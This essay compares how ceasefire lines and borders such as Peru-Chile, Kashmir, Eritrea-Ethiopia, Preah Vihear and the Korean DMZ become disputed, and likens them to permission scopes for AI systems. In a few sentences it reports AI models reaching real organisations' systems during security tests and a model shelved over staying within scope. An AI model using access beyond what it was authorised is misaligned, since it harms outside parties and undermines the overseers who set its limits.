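# How boundary rules become disputed when they are not precisely defined: ceasefire lines, borders and permissions for AI systems

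## What must a boundary rule contain before anyone can check it?

A boundary rule divides places or actions into permitted and forbidden. Border treaties and ceasefire agreements contain such rules, and so do a company's instructions to an AI system about which files it may open and which machines it may use. The people who write these rules tend to agree on general words first. Problems arise later, when somebody has to decide a particular case that the words don't settle.

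Peru and Chile have a small dispute of this sort over where their land border starts on the Pacific coast. The International Court of Justice (2014), in its judgment on their maritime boundary, recorded that both countries accept that the Treaty of Lima of 1929 settled the land border, and that the border starts at a point on the coast called Concordia, ten kilometres north of the bridge over the river Lluta. By Peru's account, the two foreign ministers told their surveyors in 1930 to find the point by drawing an arc with a radius of ten kilometres around the bridge and taking the place where it meets the ocean. The surveyors were also to put a marker on the arc, as close to the sea as it could stand without the waves destroying it. They built Boundary Marker No. 1 roughly 200 metres inland. Peru holds that the border starts where the arc meets the ocean, while Chile holds that it starts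 at the marker.

Peru and Chile disagree about where their border runs, and about nine acres of desert lie between their two readings. In October 2015, Peru's Congress created a new district with Point Concordia as its southern limit. Chile protested, and its foreign minister called the land "national territory", according to Peru Reports' *Peru and Chile in new border dispute* (2015). *The Depiction of International Boundaries on Topographic Maps*, by the geographer Gerald Blake (1995), calls this kind of disagreement a "positional" dispute, in which the parties accept the general course of the boundary but disagree about its precise location.

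### Four requirements

The 1930 instructions were not sloppy. They amount to an operational definition, meaning a definition that names the measurement or test by which people decide a case: here a bridge, a radius and a shoreline. Plenty of boundary rules offer much less. But a test is only part of what a checker needs. To decide cases under a boundary rule, and to get the same answer as the other side, a checker needs four things:

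1. a description of the line or condition;
2. the reference data on which the description relies, such as a map, a set of coordinates, a list of members or a list of systems;
3. a way of measuring, with a stated tolerance;
4. someone or something that decides when the sources conflict.

The ceasefire line that India and Pakistan agreed in Kashmir in 1949 became disputed where its written description was imprecise. According to the Centre for Policy Research, an Indian think tank, the two sides marked more than 740 kilometres of the line on the ground. In the high mountains, where there were few landmarks, the text followed compass directions, and it described the last stretch only as running "thence North to the glaciers". The two sides agreed not to mark the segment beyond a map point known as NJ 9842. The think tank's account still treats the whole line as delineated, whereas the journalist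 Barry Bearak wrote that the line stopped short of the massifs. India and Pakistan have since based rival claims to the Siachen glacier on different readings of "thence North to the glaciers". A post on the glacier is an undetermined case, meaning one that the boundary rule as written does not settle.

Coordinates can mislead in a way that is hard to notice if a boundary rule doesn't name their datum, the reference frame that ties coordinates to positions on the earth. The 1930 coordinates of Boundary Marker No. 1, from astronomical observation, are 18°21′03″ S, 70°22′56″ W. A Peruvian law of 2005 puts Point Concordia at 18°21′08″ S, 70°22′39″ W on WGS 84, the datum that satellite positioning uses. Anyone who plotted both pairs on one map without converting them would place Concordia about 500 metres east, or inland, of the marker, when in fact the marker is farther inland. Both pairs are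 precise to the second of arc, but without the datum they can mislead by several hundred metres.

Then there is tolerance. A legal boundary has no width, as Blake points out, but every drawing of one does. His example is the armistice line of 1949 between Israel and Jordan, which the negotiators drew with a thick blue pencil. On the ground the stroke covered a strip 250 metres wide, with villages, roads and orchards under it. Evidence can be too coarse in the same way. In the Peruvian case the two governments' proposed starting points for the sea boundary lay eight seconds of latitude apart, or about 250 metres, and the International Court of Justice found that the records of fishing and other practice at sea lacked the detail to be useful at that distance. (It also thought them legally insignificant.)

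The fourth requirement, someone with the power to make a measurement final for both sides, is the easiest for drafters to overlook because there is nothing to decide when the rule is signed. Southern Lebanon has a line, reference data and a competent surveyor. The United Nations mapped the Blue Line, which *UN says Israeli wall crosses Lebanon border* (Ward, 2025) describes as the de facto border. In October 2025 peacekeepers from UNIFIL, the UN force there, surveyed a concrete wall that the Israeli army had built southwest of the village of Yaroun. UNIFIL (2025) announced that the wall crossed the line and cut off more than 4,000 square metres of Lebanese land. It found that a section of a second wall, southeast of the village, also crossed the line, but that a third wall, farther along, was on the southern side. The Israeli army acknowledged building a wall but denied that it stood on Lebanese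 territory, according to L'Orient Today's *UNIFIL says Israel is building walls inside Lebanon*. UNIFIL could check the walls against the line, inform the army of its findings and ask it to move the walls, but it had no power to make its measurement final for both sides.

A court doesn't always fill the gap either. The International Court of Justice had undisputed jurisdiction over the maritime boundary between Peru and Chile, and it ruled that the boundary starts where the parallel of latitude through Boundary Marker No. 1 meets the low-water line. Neither country had asked it to locate Point Concordia, where the land border starts, so it took no position on that and observed that the two starting points might not coincide. It also left the two governments to work out the exact coordinates of the maritime boundary.

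An incomplete rule can still be valid. States live with vague borders for generations, and a rule that nobody can check in one place may work well everywhere else. Some drafters also don't want a checkable rule. A speed limit of 90 km/h fixes in advance what drivers must do, while "drive reasonably" leaves that to later judgment, which is sometimes the better choice.

### The rule as a function

One can write the four requirements as a function, in the mathematical sense of something that takes inputs and returns an output:

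**check(case, reference data) → "inside", "outside" or "undetermined"**

"Inside" means within the region or set that the rule names. A case inside a forbidden zone is a violation, while a case inside a set of permitted systems is allowed. The function consists of the description and the method of measurement. The decider is separate from it and receives the cases that the function returns as undetermined.

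Take the rule "no armed personnel within 2 km of the line". This sets up a buffer zone, a strip beside a line in which forces or activities are restricted. Let *d* be the measured distance from a soldier to the line, and *t* the largest error that the measurement could contain. Then, for someone who clearly counts as armed personnel, the function returns:

- "inside" if *d* + *t* is at most 2,000 metres;
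- "outside" if *d* − *t* is more than 2,000 metres;
- "undetermined" otherwise.

Suppose the line were as thick as the 1949 pencil stroke and the inspectors measured from its middle. The true line could lie up to 125 metres to either side. Satellite positioning adds perhaps two metres, the accuracy that Blake gave for good equipment in 1995, so *t* is 127. A soldier 1,800 metres away is inside and one 2,200 metres away is outside, wherever the line runs under the pencil stroke. The status of anyone between 1,873 and 2,127 metres away is undetermined. If surveyors fixed the line itself to within two metres, *t* would fall to four and the undetermined strip would shrink from 254 metres to eight.

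If a policeman with a pistol stands 500 metres from the line, better instruments cannot settle whether a rule on "armed personnel" applies to him. His distance is known, but the rule does not specify whether the term includes police, and only a redraft or a decision can settle that. The same is true when two official maps put the line in different places, unless the parties have agreed an order of precedence, which ranks text, map, coordinates and markers for cases where they conflict.

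The third value, undetermined, also tends to disappear when each side runs the check alone. Chile's foreign minister said in 2015 that there was no "terrestrial triangle", as Peruvians call the nine acres. *El triángulo terrestre jurídica y políticamente*, an article in a Peruvian journal of international law, also explains that no official text between the two countries uses the name, on the ground that the area is simply Peruvian. Each side uses its own starting point and gets a definite answer. The result is undetermined only when the check is limited to reference data that both sides accept.

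### Two rules side by side

The second example is an instruction an employer might give an AI system that can operate software by itself: "the assistant may use the company's test systems". It sets the assistant's scope, meaning the systems, data and actions it is authorised to use. Scope has become a practical worry for developers. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model's release in September 2026, and that one reason its head of safety systems gave was that the model fell short on staying within scope and authorisation.

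Both example rules are short and sound clear. This is what each leaves open:

| | "No armed personnel within 2 km of the line" | "The assistant may use the company's test systems" |
|---|---|---|
| **Description** | Do police count, or soldiers whose weapons are in a parked truck? Does the ban cover both sides of the line? | Does "use" include changing settings, deleting data, or reaching another system through a test system? |
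| **Reference data** | Which map, coordinates or markers fix the line, and on which datum? | Which list names the test systems, and who keeps it current? Does a test machine with real customer records on it belong there? |
| **Measurement and tolerance** | Along the slope or on the flat? With what instrument, and how near to 2,000 metres is too near to call? | How does anyone confirm which machine an address leads to? How old may the list be? |
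| **Decider** | Who rules when the two sides' surveys differ? | Who rules when the list and the label on the machine disagree, and may the assistant go ahead in the meantime? |

The way distance is measured on a slope can affect whether a post is inside the buffer zone. A post that is 1,950 metres from the line on a flat map and 600 metres above it is about 2,040 metres away in a straight line. The map distance puts the post inside the zone and the straight-line distance puts it outside, even if both measurements are accurate.

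The assistant has no distance to measure, so the natural check is to look the machine up on a list. This works only if the company has declared the list complete, because only then does a machine's absence mean it is "outside". If an engineer started the list last spring and nobody has updated it, absence means very little, and the check should return "undetermined".

Wrong reference data are worse than missing data, because the check still returns a definite answer, which may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. According to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, the model in each incident had been given an attack exercise and told that its environment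 was a simulation without internet access. That statement was false because the outside testing environments were misconfigured. A check that relied on it would have counted every machine within reach as a test system and returned "inside" for a stranger's server.

### Where the content comes from

Border specialists have long divided the work of supplying this content into stages. In allocation, statesmen agree in broad terms who gets which territory. In delimitation, negotiators define the boundary in an agreement, using words, a map or coordinates. In demarcation, surveyors locate that boundary on the ground and mark it. In maintenance, the two states keep the markers and records in good enough condition for people to find the boundary again. The name of the last stage varies. Blake calls it "management", while *Principles of Boundary Demarcation & Maintenance* (Pratt, 2022) uses "administration"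 for the last stage of the older model and adds maintenance as a separate stage.

Delimitation produces the description and, ideally, the reference data to go with it. Demarcation then produces a second set of reference data, in the form of concrete markers, which may not match the first. Blake reports that where the two differ, a demarcation that both parties carried out jointly takes precedence over the agreement. That convention is of limited help on the Peruvian coast, because it ranks the sources but can't settle what one of them means. Peru argues that the marker was only ever a point on the arc, and doesn't dispute where the marker stands.

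Boundary markers need maintenance. The disappearance of a single marker contributed to the boundary dispute between Iraq and Kuwait for years, and one attempt to re-establish the line relied on "the most southerly date palms at Safwan". Peru and Chile maintain their markers. Their joint boundary commission met on 29 January 2026 to review the repair and replacement of markers, according to the official notice *Perú y Chile celebran octava reunión de la Comisión Mixta Permanente* (2026).

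### How far the comparison goes

Boundary rules for both territory and software need reference data and a decision procedure. A rule that refers to "the line" or "the test systems" cannot be checked until the parties have specified where the line runs or which systems are included. A software rule can be made executable by writing it in a formal policy language, so that a computer returns a decision for a given case, but the computer still needs a list of the test systems.

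Software permissions differ from ceasefire lines and borders in how they can be enforced. A boundary marker shows people where the line is but can't stop them from crossing it. UNIFIL's surveyors found the Yaroun wall when it was already standing. A fence or wall does stop people, but it stops armed men and farmers alike. Software can use a reference monitor, a component that checks every action against the policy before it takes effect and can block any action outside the boundary.

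Two governments can leave a case about a border or ceasefire line undetermined for decades, but a reference monitor must respond to each action immediately by refusing it, allowing it, or holding it and asking a person. Whoever configures the monitor therefore has to choose a default for undetermined cases, including those that nobody foresaw. The company has the authority to make that choice because it owns the systems and wrote the rule, whereas two states have no common superior, and neither can choose who decides without the other's consent.

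## How do surveyors turn an agreement into a line on the ground?

Two states that have agreed on a border in words usually leave it to a joint commission to locate it on the ground. Surveyors from both sides take part, because a line measured by only one side would do little to settle the border. Israel and Jordan marked their border this way under their 1994 peace treaty. *International Boundary Making* (Pinther, Robertson and colleagues, 2013), a guide from the International Federation of Surveyors, treats their border as the model case. The guide isn't neutral about it, since its editor, Haim Srebro, had chaired the Joint Team of Experts that marked the border. But the case shows how the procedure works when both governments want it to succeed.

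### From treaty to pillar

The Joint Team's members advised the negotiators before there was a treaty. The treaty then gave the team the job of marking the border and listing its coordinates.

Before measuring anything, the team needed a datum. *Surveyors Role in Delineation and Demarcation of International Land Boundaries* (Adler, 2002) recommends that every boundary have its own datum, independent of the national ones and free of military secrecy. Israel and Jordan built theirs from twelve points, six in each country, and observed all twelve with satellite receivers on the same day. Every later coordinate refers to this datum, which rules out the kind of plotting error that was possible at Concordia.

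The two sides used orthophotos as base maps. These are aerial photographs corrected so that distances can be measured on them. Hostile states rarely share a map, and their own maps differ in language, place names and symbols, and often in where they put the border. A photograph avoids most of these differences, and surveyors can match it to the ground around them. Pinther and colleagues generally used orthophotos at 1:10,000, where a millimetre covers ten metres. They warn against marking a border from a line on a 1:250,000 map, where a millimetre covers 250 metres.

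The team then has to interpret the text. The old border here came from a British order of 1922, which ran the line "up the center of the Wady Arabah", a flat valley bed several kilometres wide. Such wording gets harder to apply with age, because trees, wells and buildings disappear and place names change. A ridge or a dry river bed may also never have been a single line. Some treaties therefore allow the surveyors to depart from the text. Costa Rica and Nicaragua allowed departures of up to one mile in 1886, whereas Ecuador and Peru set no limit in 1942.

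Three mixed field teams carried the orthophotos along the border between the Dead Sea and the Red Sea. They located each point, put in a temporary marker and measured its position relative to nearby witness marks, so that others could find it again. Later, 124 pillars replaced the temporary markers. Each side separately calculated the pillars' coordinates to within a decimetre, and the team took the average as final. Under the treaty, this list of coordinates "shall be binding and shall take precedence over the maps".

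The signatures on such a list matter as much as the numbers. Egyptian and Israeli surveyors produced a similar album for their border, with satellite measurements and three aerial photographs of every pillar. They agreed on all of it in 1996, but the Egyptian team never got political approval to sign.

The markers then need maintenance indefinitely. Salt water broke up the concrete pillar on the shore of the Gulf of Aqaba, and the joint team replaced it with one of special concrete. A long pipe took the place of a standard pillar in the mud south of the Dead Sea's salt pans. Neglect can leave conflicting pillars, which are worse than missing ones. When surveyors traced the 1906 Egyptian border in 1981, they found pillars from several rounds of renewal standing near one another in the sand, and a windstorm uncovered others away from the newly marked line.

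### When the sources disagree

Even careful work leaves a border with several descriptions, and sooner or later two of them conflict. Pinther and colleagues recommend this order of precedence:

1. precise boundary documentation signed by both states;
2. the original pillars, where they still stand;
3. a list of the pillars' coordinates;
4. the line as maps show it;
5. a sketch or diagram without a coordinate grid;
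6. the verbal description.

This ranking roughly reverses the order in which the evidence is produced, since the negotiators' words come first but carry the least weight. Once both states have signed a survey, or their citizens have lived beside a pillar for decades, that joint acceptance is much better evidence of what the two sides agreed to than an old sentence. The tribunal that settled a boundary dispute between Egypt and Israel in 1988 held that a jointly demarcated line would prevail over the agreement itself. It also refused to fix one location from a 1:100,000 map because the scale was too small. Acceptance can also make a flawed map binding, as the International Court of Justice found in the Preah Vihear temple case.

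The ranking is a proposal from engineers, who say that they aren't legal experts and that drafters should write an order of precedence into the treaty. Although the documentation ranks first, it may still be challenged on the basis of pillars that both states have long accepted, unless the states have agreed that the documentation prevails.

The guide tests its ranking on Aqaba. The 1922 order placed the start of the border two miles west of the town. In 1946 surveyors marked the start with a pillar near the middle of the gulf's northern shore, and the survey directors of both territories signed the report. An armistice map that Israel and Jordan signed in 1949 put the start at the northwestern corner of the gulf, about a mile and a half farther west, and Jordan relied on that map in 1994. Under the guide's ranking, the signed report and the pillar outrank the map. But Israel and Jordan had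 both signed the map, so the ranking alone doesn't quite settle the dispute. Israel's case is stronger because, under the armistice agreement, the armistice lines did not prejudice later borders, and because most Jordanian maps showed the 1946 line.

Adler would rather prevent such conflicts than rank them. He calls the statesmen, diplomats and lawyers who make boundaries architects, and the surveyors and mappers engineers. He wants the engineers in the negotiations, to "bring the terrain" to the table and to check what each phrase will require in the field. Otherwise the demarcation team has to fill the gaps in the treaty, and any departure it makes from the text can start a new dispute. Adler ran Israel's national survey for 21 years and is arguing for his own profession, but the example of the Wadi Arabah supports his case. A surveyor could have told the drafters that a valley floor several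 kilometres wide has no obvious centre line. But a surveyor can't remove an ambiguity that the negotiators need in order to sign at all, and Pinther and colleagues concede that peace talks tend to produce such ambiguities.

### Sixty kilometres from the coast

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000. In the Algiers Agreement of December 2000, they agreed that a commission of five lawyers would delimit and demarcate the border. Each state appointed two members, and those four chose the president. The Commission had to base the border on colonial treaties from 1900, 1902 and 1908 and could not decide by what seemed fair. Both states agreed in advance that the result would be final and binding.

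The treaty of 1908 covers the eastern sector, a thinly populated stretch of more than 300 kilometres. It puts the border "parallel to and at a distance of 60 kilometers from the coast". The two governments of the day also promised to mark the line as soon as possible, but never did. Eritrea argued that the formula only had to be applied to a map. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission rejected this in its *Decision regarding delimitation of the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia* (2002), because someone first had to decide whether islands belong to the coast, how closely the line should follow bays and headlands, where it begins, and how far surveyors may adjust it to suit the terrain.

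Ethiopia at first counted islands as part of the coast but dropped the idea in its closing argument. Both states then agreed on the mainland shore, so the Commission adopted it. The islands' effect on the border would have depended on how the distance was measured. If a row of islands lay 20 kilometres out to sea, a surveyor who drew a simplified coastline along their outer shores and moved it 60 kilometres inland would end up only 40 kilometres behind the mainland shore. This would give Ethiopia, the inland state, an extra strip 20 kilometres wide. A surveyor who instead marked all the inland points exactly 60 kilometres from the nearest shore would get the same border with or without the islands, because a straight line from an inland point to an island crosses the mainland shore first.

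Bays and headlands caused more trouble. Ethiopia and Eritrea each proposed simplifying the coastline and moving the result inland, with Eritrea using arcs of circles to simplify it. The two methods gave nearly the same border in many places, but the Commission observed that both introduced "a measure of subjective choice" although they were presented as objective. It preferred to use the actual coastline from a satellite image and shift its whole shape 60 kilometres inland, at right angles to the coast's general direction.

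The shifted line stays exactly 60 kilometres from the nearest point on the coast only if the coast is straight, although the Commission said this would be true of every point on the line. Suppose a headland ten kilometres long and ten wide juts out from an otherwise straight shore. The shifted line includes a copy of the headland, whose tip is 60 kilometres from the real tip but only about 50 from the shore on either side. A border that kept 60 kilometres from the nearest shore would hardly bend there. Behind this headland the two readings differ by almost ten kilometres, or roughly 100 square kilometres of land, and the treaty's wording fits both.

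Both states recognised that a border repeating every bend of the coast would be unmanageable, so the Commission replaced the curve with straight lines between a small number of points. It also departed from the 60-kilometre line at Bure, a town on the Ethiopian side of that line. In 1994 officials of both countries had signed a report that treated Bure as the border crossing, and the Commission therefore ran the border midway between the two checkpoints.

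These points were still approximate. *Title, Control, and Closure* (2007), a law journal article on the case, points out that the Commission had rounded its coordinates to a tenth of a minute of arc, about 180 metres on the ground. The demarcation was to make them more precise.

### A border without pillars

Both governments announced in April 2002 that they accepted the decision. Work in the eastern sector then went much as the surveyors' guide recommends. By August 2003 a field team had chosen sites for all the pillars there, and the number of points had grown from eleven in 2002 to 35. Some of the new points lay off the original line, which the treaty of 1908 allowed where the terrain required it, but the gains and losses of land balanced almost exactly.

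Demarcation stalled over access to the central and western sectors, and accuracy had little to do with it. According to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission's *Statement by the Commission* (2006), Ethiopia would let the Commission put up pillars in the east but not begin work in the centre and west. Eritrea would not allow pillars in the east unless work began in all three sectors at once. Ethiopia had asked for the line to move wherever it split a village or cut a road, and the Commission replied that it could change the line only in cases of "manifest impracticability". In September 2003 Ethiopia complained to the United Nations of "illegal, unjust and irresponsible decisions" about parts of the central sector and about Badme, the village where the war had begun.

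According to the Commission, both states then obstructed the work. Ethiopia refused flight permits, gave no security guarantees for the demarcation staff and fell behind on its share of the costs. Eritrea restricted the UN peacekeepers whose help the surveyors needed, banning their helicopter flights in October 2005. In July 2006 it also denied visas to the Commission's staff. The Security Council called on the two states fourteen times to meet their obligations.

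In November 2006 the Commission gave up on building pillars itself. It told the two governments that it would complete the demarcation with coordinates instead, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Commission to demarcate Ethiopia-Eritrea border* (2006). Its staff had located the border's turning points using aerial photographs and computer models of the terrain, a method the Commission considered nearly as accurate as fieldwork. The governments had twelve months to agree to put up pillars together. If they failed, the border would "automatically stand as demarcated" by the coordinates.

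The Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission's *List of Boundary Points and Coordinates* (2006) has 146 entries, illustrated by 45 maps at 1:25,000. It names its datum and gives the coordinates of fixed points to the nearest metre. Points in rivers have no coordinates, because the border there follows the middle of the main channel and moves with it. Point 112, where the eastern sector begins, is the place where the river Ragali reaches the Salt Lake. The Commission could not establish exactly where that is from fieldwork or photographs, so it estimated the position, and the list gives this rough estimate to the metre like any other fixed point. The estimate still works as a boundary point, because the coordinates the Commission chose define the border whether or not the river meets the lake there.

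The Commission argued that it could demarcate the border by coordinates alone because the Algiers Agreement aimed to end the dispute quickly, and because an international body may adapt its procedures when it can't otherwise do its job. It also cited the border between Iraq and Kuwait, where a UN commission's coordinates "constitute the final demarcation". That precedent is only a partial match, since crews did build pillars between Iraq and Kuwait. It supports the view that coordinates can be the legally decisive part of a demarcation, but it is weaker support for a demarcation that has no pillars.

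Neither government welcomed the plan. Eritrea had already refused to attend a meeting on changing the method of demarcation. Desta (2006), in *Letter dated 20 November 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Eritrea*, told the Security Council that it refused because Ethiopia had not met its obligations. According to Reuters' *Eritrea says its deadlock with Ethiopia over their unmarked border puts region's security at risk*, an adviser to Eritrea's president said that a border that existed only as coordinates on a map was a "job half-done". Ethiopia said that it would not recognise any demarcation of the contested border. The African Union reported that a last meeting in The Hague in September 2007 made no progress. The Commission dissolved when the deadline passed at the end of November, leaving 1,700 UN peacekeepers between the two armies, according to Sudan Tribune's *Eritrea-Ethiopia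 border commission dissolves*.

In July 2018 the two governments signed a declaration of peace in which they promised to carry out the boundary decision. They had already accepted the decision in 2002, but that acceptance had settled little. The legal position in 2026 still rests on the Commission's list, which is the last determination by a body that both states had authorised to fix their border.

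### Iraq and Kuwait, and the Blue Line

The text defining the border between Iraq and Kuwait was no better than the treaty of 1908. Letters exchanged in 1932 described the line as running to "a point just south of the latitude of Safwan". The marker whose disappearance caused so much trouble was a noticeboard on the old road south of the town, and apparently nobody had ever measured its position. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council called for a demarcation, and the UN Secretary-General set up a commission with three independent experts and one representative from each state.

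Adler describes how this commission placed the noticeboard. Three accounts put it 1,609, 1,250 and 1,000 metres from the corner of the old customs post. The commission judged the first two more likely and took their midpoint, 1,430 metres. It then used satellite measurement to fix the latitude of that spot to a ten-thousandth of a second of arc, about three millimetres, and ran the border west along that parallel. A long stretch of the border therefore rests on a compromise between estimates more than 350 metres apart. The commission took more trouble over the Wadi al-Batin, a dry valley farther west. It had 1,420 height profiles drawn across the valley to find the lowest points, then laid straight segments about two kilometres long so that neither state gained land overall.

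Crews marked the land border between Iraq and Kuwait with 106 monuments, most of them concrete pillars three metres high with yellow and black paint. They also buried a witness mark on each side of every pillar, so that surveyors could put the pillar back if it moved. Adler quotes a specialist's warning that borders dictated by the winner of a war tend not to last. But two decades later the UN still had a manager for the maintenance of this one, whom *International Boundary Making* thanks in its acknowledgements.

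The Iraq–Kuwait commission got its pillars built even though its starting point at Safwan was vaguer than what Eritrea and Ethiopia had almost anywhere in their eastern sector. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Commission's surveying was also thorough, so the more important difference was probably political. The Security Council demanded the Iraq–Kuwait demarcation just after Iraq had lost a war, and lack of access to the ground did not stop the work.

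In southern Lebanon, the United Nations had to identify a line that Israel and Lebanon would both treat as the limit of Israel's withdrawal in 2000. Its cartographers worked from the old border between the British and French mandates, which a joint field commission had marked in 1921 and 1922 and the two powers had confirmed in 1923. They searched for records of that survey, but Pinther and colleagues report that no jointly certified documentation existed. They write that this made the talks with both sides difficult, and that proper records would have prevented the difficulties. The last claim is too strong, because records could have shown where the 1923 border ran, but Israel and Lebanon would still have had to accept it as the withdrawal line, which they had not negotiated as a border.

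Modern surveying is accurate to several centimetres, so measurement is no longer the weak point on the Blue Line. Pinther and colleagues call this accuracy ten times better than most land borders need and a hundred times better than most existing borders have. If the wall near Yaroun were one kilometre long, it would have to stray from the line by only four metres on average to cut off the 4,000 square metres that UNIFIL reported. Surveyors might miss a deviation that small if their measurements were accurate only to several metres, but modern surveying detects it easily. UNIFIL's survey still did not settle the matter with the Israeli army.

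The same limit applies to the list of 146 points. Using the function from the previous section, a surveyor can classify any army post near a fixed stretch of the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia as "inside" or "outside", with an error of a few metres. The answer is legally binding on both states, but it helps in practice only if both use the list as their reference data. In 2006 Ethiopia said that it would not.

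## How can one agreed line end up in several places?

Two armies can accept the same agreement, apply it honestly, and still put the line tens or hundreds of metres apart. Eritrea and Ethiopia have a single list of coordinates, but older lines often have only a drawing, a sentence of description and some posts. The drawn line is wide enough to cover a strip of ground, the description may not match the drawing, and the posts disappear over time. If the line follows a river, the river may also move.

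### The width of a pencil line

A pencil line one millimetre wide covers a 50-metre strip of ground on a 1:50,000 map and a 200-metre strip on a 1:200,000 map. If one cartographer traces its northern edge and another its southern edge, their lines will be that far apart, though neither has made a mistake. Enlarging the map doesn't narrow the gap. A 1:200,000 map enlarged four times has a scale of 1:50,000, but the pencil line is then four millimetres wide and still covers 200 metres.

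Scale also limits the shapes a map can show. A bend in a ridge 100 metres across takes up half a millimetre at 1:200,000, so the drawn line hides it. Surveyors who later walk the ridge will find bends that the map lacks, and will need to know whether the boundary follows the ridge or the line on the map.

### A watershed and a map that disagree

Thailand and Cambodia have argued over that choice for most of a century. In 1904 Siam (now Thailand) and France, which ruled Cambodia, agreed that the border in the Dangrek mountains would follow the watershed. The watershed separates water running north into Siam from water running south into Cambodia. This is close to an operational definition, since surveyors can check which way water runs. A joint commission was to fix the line on the ground.

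French officers drew the maps at Siam's request, using a scale of 1:200,000. One sheet put the clifftop temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the true watershed ran along the cliff, which would put the temple in Thailand. The temple complex is about 800 metres long, or four millimetres on the map.

Thai forces occupied the temple after France left Cambodia, and Cambodia took the case to the International Court of Justice. The Court ruled for Cambodia in 1962, by nine votes to three. It based its decision on Siam's conduct after the map was made, and did not hold that the map had been binding from the start. The joint commission had stopped working before the French officers finished the map, and no record showed that it had ever approved the line at the temple. But Siamese officials received the maps in 1908, circulated them and raised no objection. The interior minister,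 Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies. When he visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him there under a French flag, and Siam again did not object. A Thai survey in 1934 and 1935 found that the map's line departed from the watershed, but Thailand did not raise this in its later border negotiations with France.

Thailand argued that it had accepted the map by mistake. The Court replied that a state can't rely on an error it could have noticed, and the map plainly marked the temple. The Court then resolved the conflict between text and map by asking what the two states had wanted from their treaty. It reasoned that they had wanted a final border and, by accepting the map, had preferred its line to the watershed, wherever that was. The Court therefore didn't have to locate the watershed.

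This reasoning is persuasive for the temple, a famous site that officials on both sides knew. It is harder to apply to a nameless slope, where an official in Bangkok could hardly have spotted an error in a line covering 200 metres. The Court also confined its formal ruling to the temple and its vicinity. In 2013, after Cambodia asked it to interpret the judgment, the Court held that the whole promontory on which the temple stands belongs to Cambodia. But it declined to say how to transfer the line on the French sheet to the ground, and left that to the two governments.

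Cambodia still relies on the French maps at 1:200,000, while Thailand uses a newer 1:50,000 series that follows its interpretation of the watershed. The Thai maps are more detailed, but Cambodia never agreed to the line on them. There is a stronger case that both countries accepted the French maps, but those are too coarse to show which side of a trench the border is on. Even if the two governments adopted a rule for which map prevails, they would still have to survey the line together.

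In May 2025 Thai and Cambodian troops exchanged fire in a disputed area near the Laotian border, and a Cambodian soldier died. Cambodia then sought another ruling from the International Court of Justice, on four other places along the border, but Thailand does not accept the Court's jurisdiction. Five days of fighting in July, with artillery and air strikes, killed dozens and drove some 300,000 people from their homes. The two sides fought again in December until a new ceasefire on the 27th. Because the two countries use different maps, each army could describe its advance as the defence of its own territory, though the maps don't explain why the governments went to war after living with them for decades.

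### Rivers and missing posts

Negotiators like to use rivers as borders because everybody can see them. Under the usual rule in international law, a border in a river moves with the river when the banks shift gradually, but stays in the old bed when the river suddenly cuts a new channel. Applying this rule requires good records of where the river used to be. The Rio Grande, the border between Mexico and the United States, moved south at El Paso in the nineteenth century, partly by slow erosion and partly in floods. In 1911 arbitrators divided the disputed land along the river's 1864 channel. The United States rejected the award, partly arguing that nobody could locate that channel any more. The two governments settled the dispute in 1963 and later put the river in a concrete bed.

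A post marks a point on the line more precisely than a river does, and far more precisely than a pencil stroke on a map, but only while the post stands. Suppose surveyors set three posts along a line, with the middle one at a bend, 60 metres off the straight path between its neighbours. If the middle post disappears and somebody draws a straight line between the other two, the line moves by up to 60 metres. People can go back to the map to find the bend, but they can then place it only to within the width of the pencil stroke.

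### The Korean line of 1953

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 drew a line between the two armies. The American-led United Nations Command signed the armistice on one side, and North Korea and China on the other. No peace treaty followed, so the line is still in force. The armistice maps in DocsTeach's *Military Demarcation Line and the Northern and Southern Borders of Demilitarized Zone* (1953) show three lines. The middle one is the Military Demarcation Line, and the outer two, each two kilometres from it, are the edges of a buffer zone called the Demilitarized Zone.

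Negotiators drew the demarcation line in pencil on a 1:50,000 map. Antena 3 (2026), a Romanian broadcaster retelling a New York Times report, says the line covers a strip of ground about 50 metres wide. At that scale, 50 metres corresponds to a pencil stroke one millimetre wide.

The two sides then put up 1,292 markers, about 200 metres apart, to show where in that strip the line ran. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As North Korea hardens the DMZ* (2026) describes the line as the notional one that joins these markers. The United Nations Command, however, told a South Korean news agency that the armistice's first map volume "established and depicted" the line, according to Lokmat Times' *UN Command says military boundary between two Koreas under its authority* (2025). The difference hardly mattered while all the markers stood.

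Each side was responsible for repairing some of the markers. Steve Tharp, a retired American officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that the North Koreans stopped repairing theirs in the early 1970s and began shooting at the other side's repair teams. Regular upkeep ended in 1973 after a clash during repairs. Antena 3 reports that the clash killed dozens of soldiers on both sides. Wind, floods and landslides have since removed most of the markers. Chun In-bum, a South Korean general, told The Washington Times that nobody replaces them because a team would first have to agree with the other side on the exact spots.

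Counts of the surviving markers differ:

| Source | Markers left |
|---|---|
| Study by the United Nations Command about a decade before 2024, unpublished, as Tharp recalls it | 5 percent, or about 65 |
| Antena 3, October 2026 | under 200 |
| South Korean military, December 2025 | about 200 that it can identify |
| South Korean defence ministry, October 2026 | about 250 |

Nobody has been replacing markers, so the higher figures don't mean that the line is better marked than before. The people counting may have used different tests, since a rusty stump can still be there but be impossible to identify from the southern side. Even if 250 markers remain on the 248-kilometre line, the average gap between them has grown from about 200 metres to about a kilometre.

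In 2018, when relations briefly improved, the two armies agreed to demolish some guard posts in the zone and inspect each other's work. Their officers tried to meet on the demarcation line but could not agree where it was. According to Antena 3, they couldn't use common coordinates either, because the South navigated with the American GPS and the North with the Russian GLONASS. They raised yellow flags at the proposed meeting points instead.

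The bigger obstacle was probably that each army had kept its own version of the line to itself. The use of different satellites probably mattered less, since surveyors can convert coordinates between systems.

### Three versions

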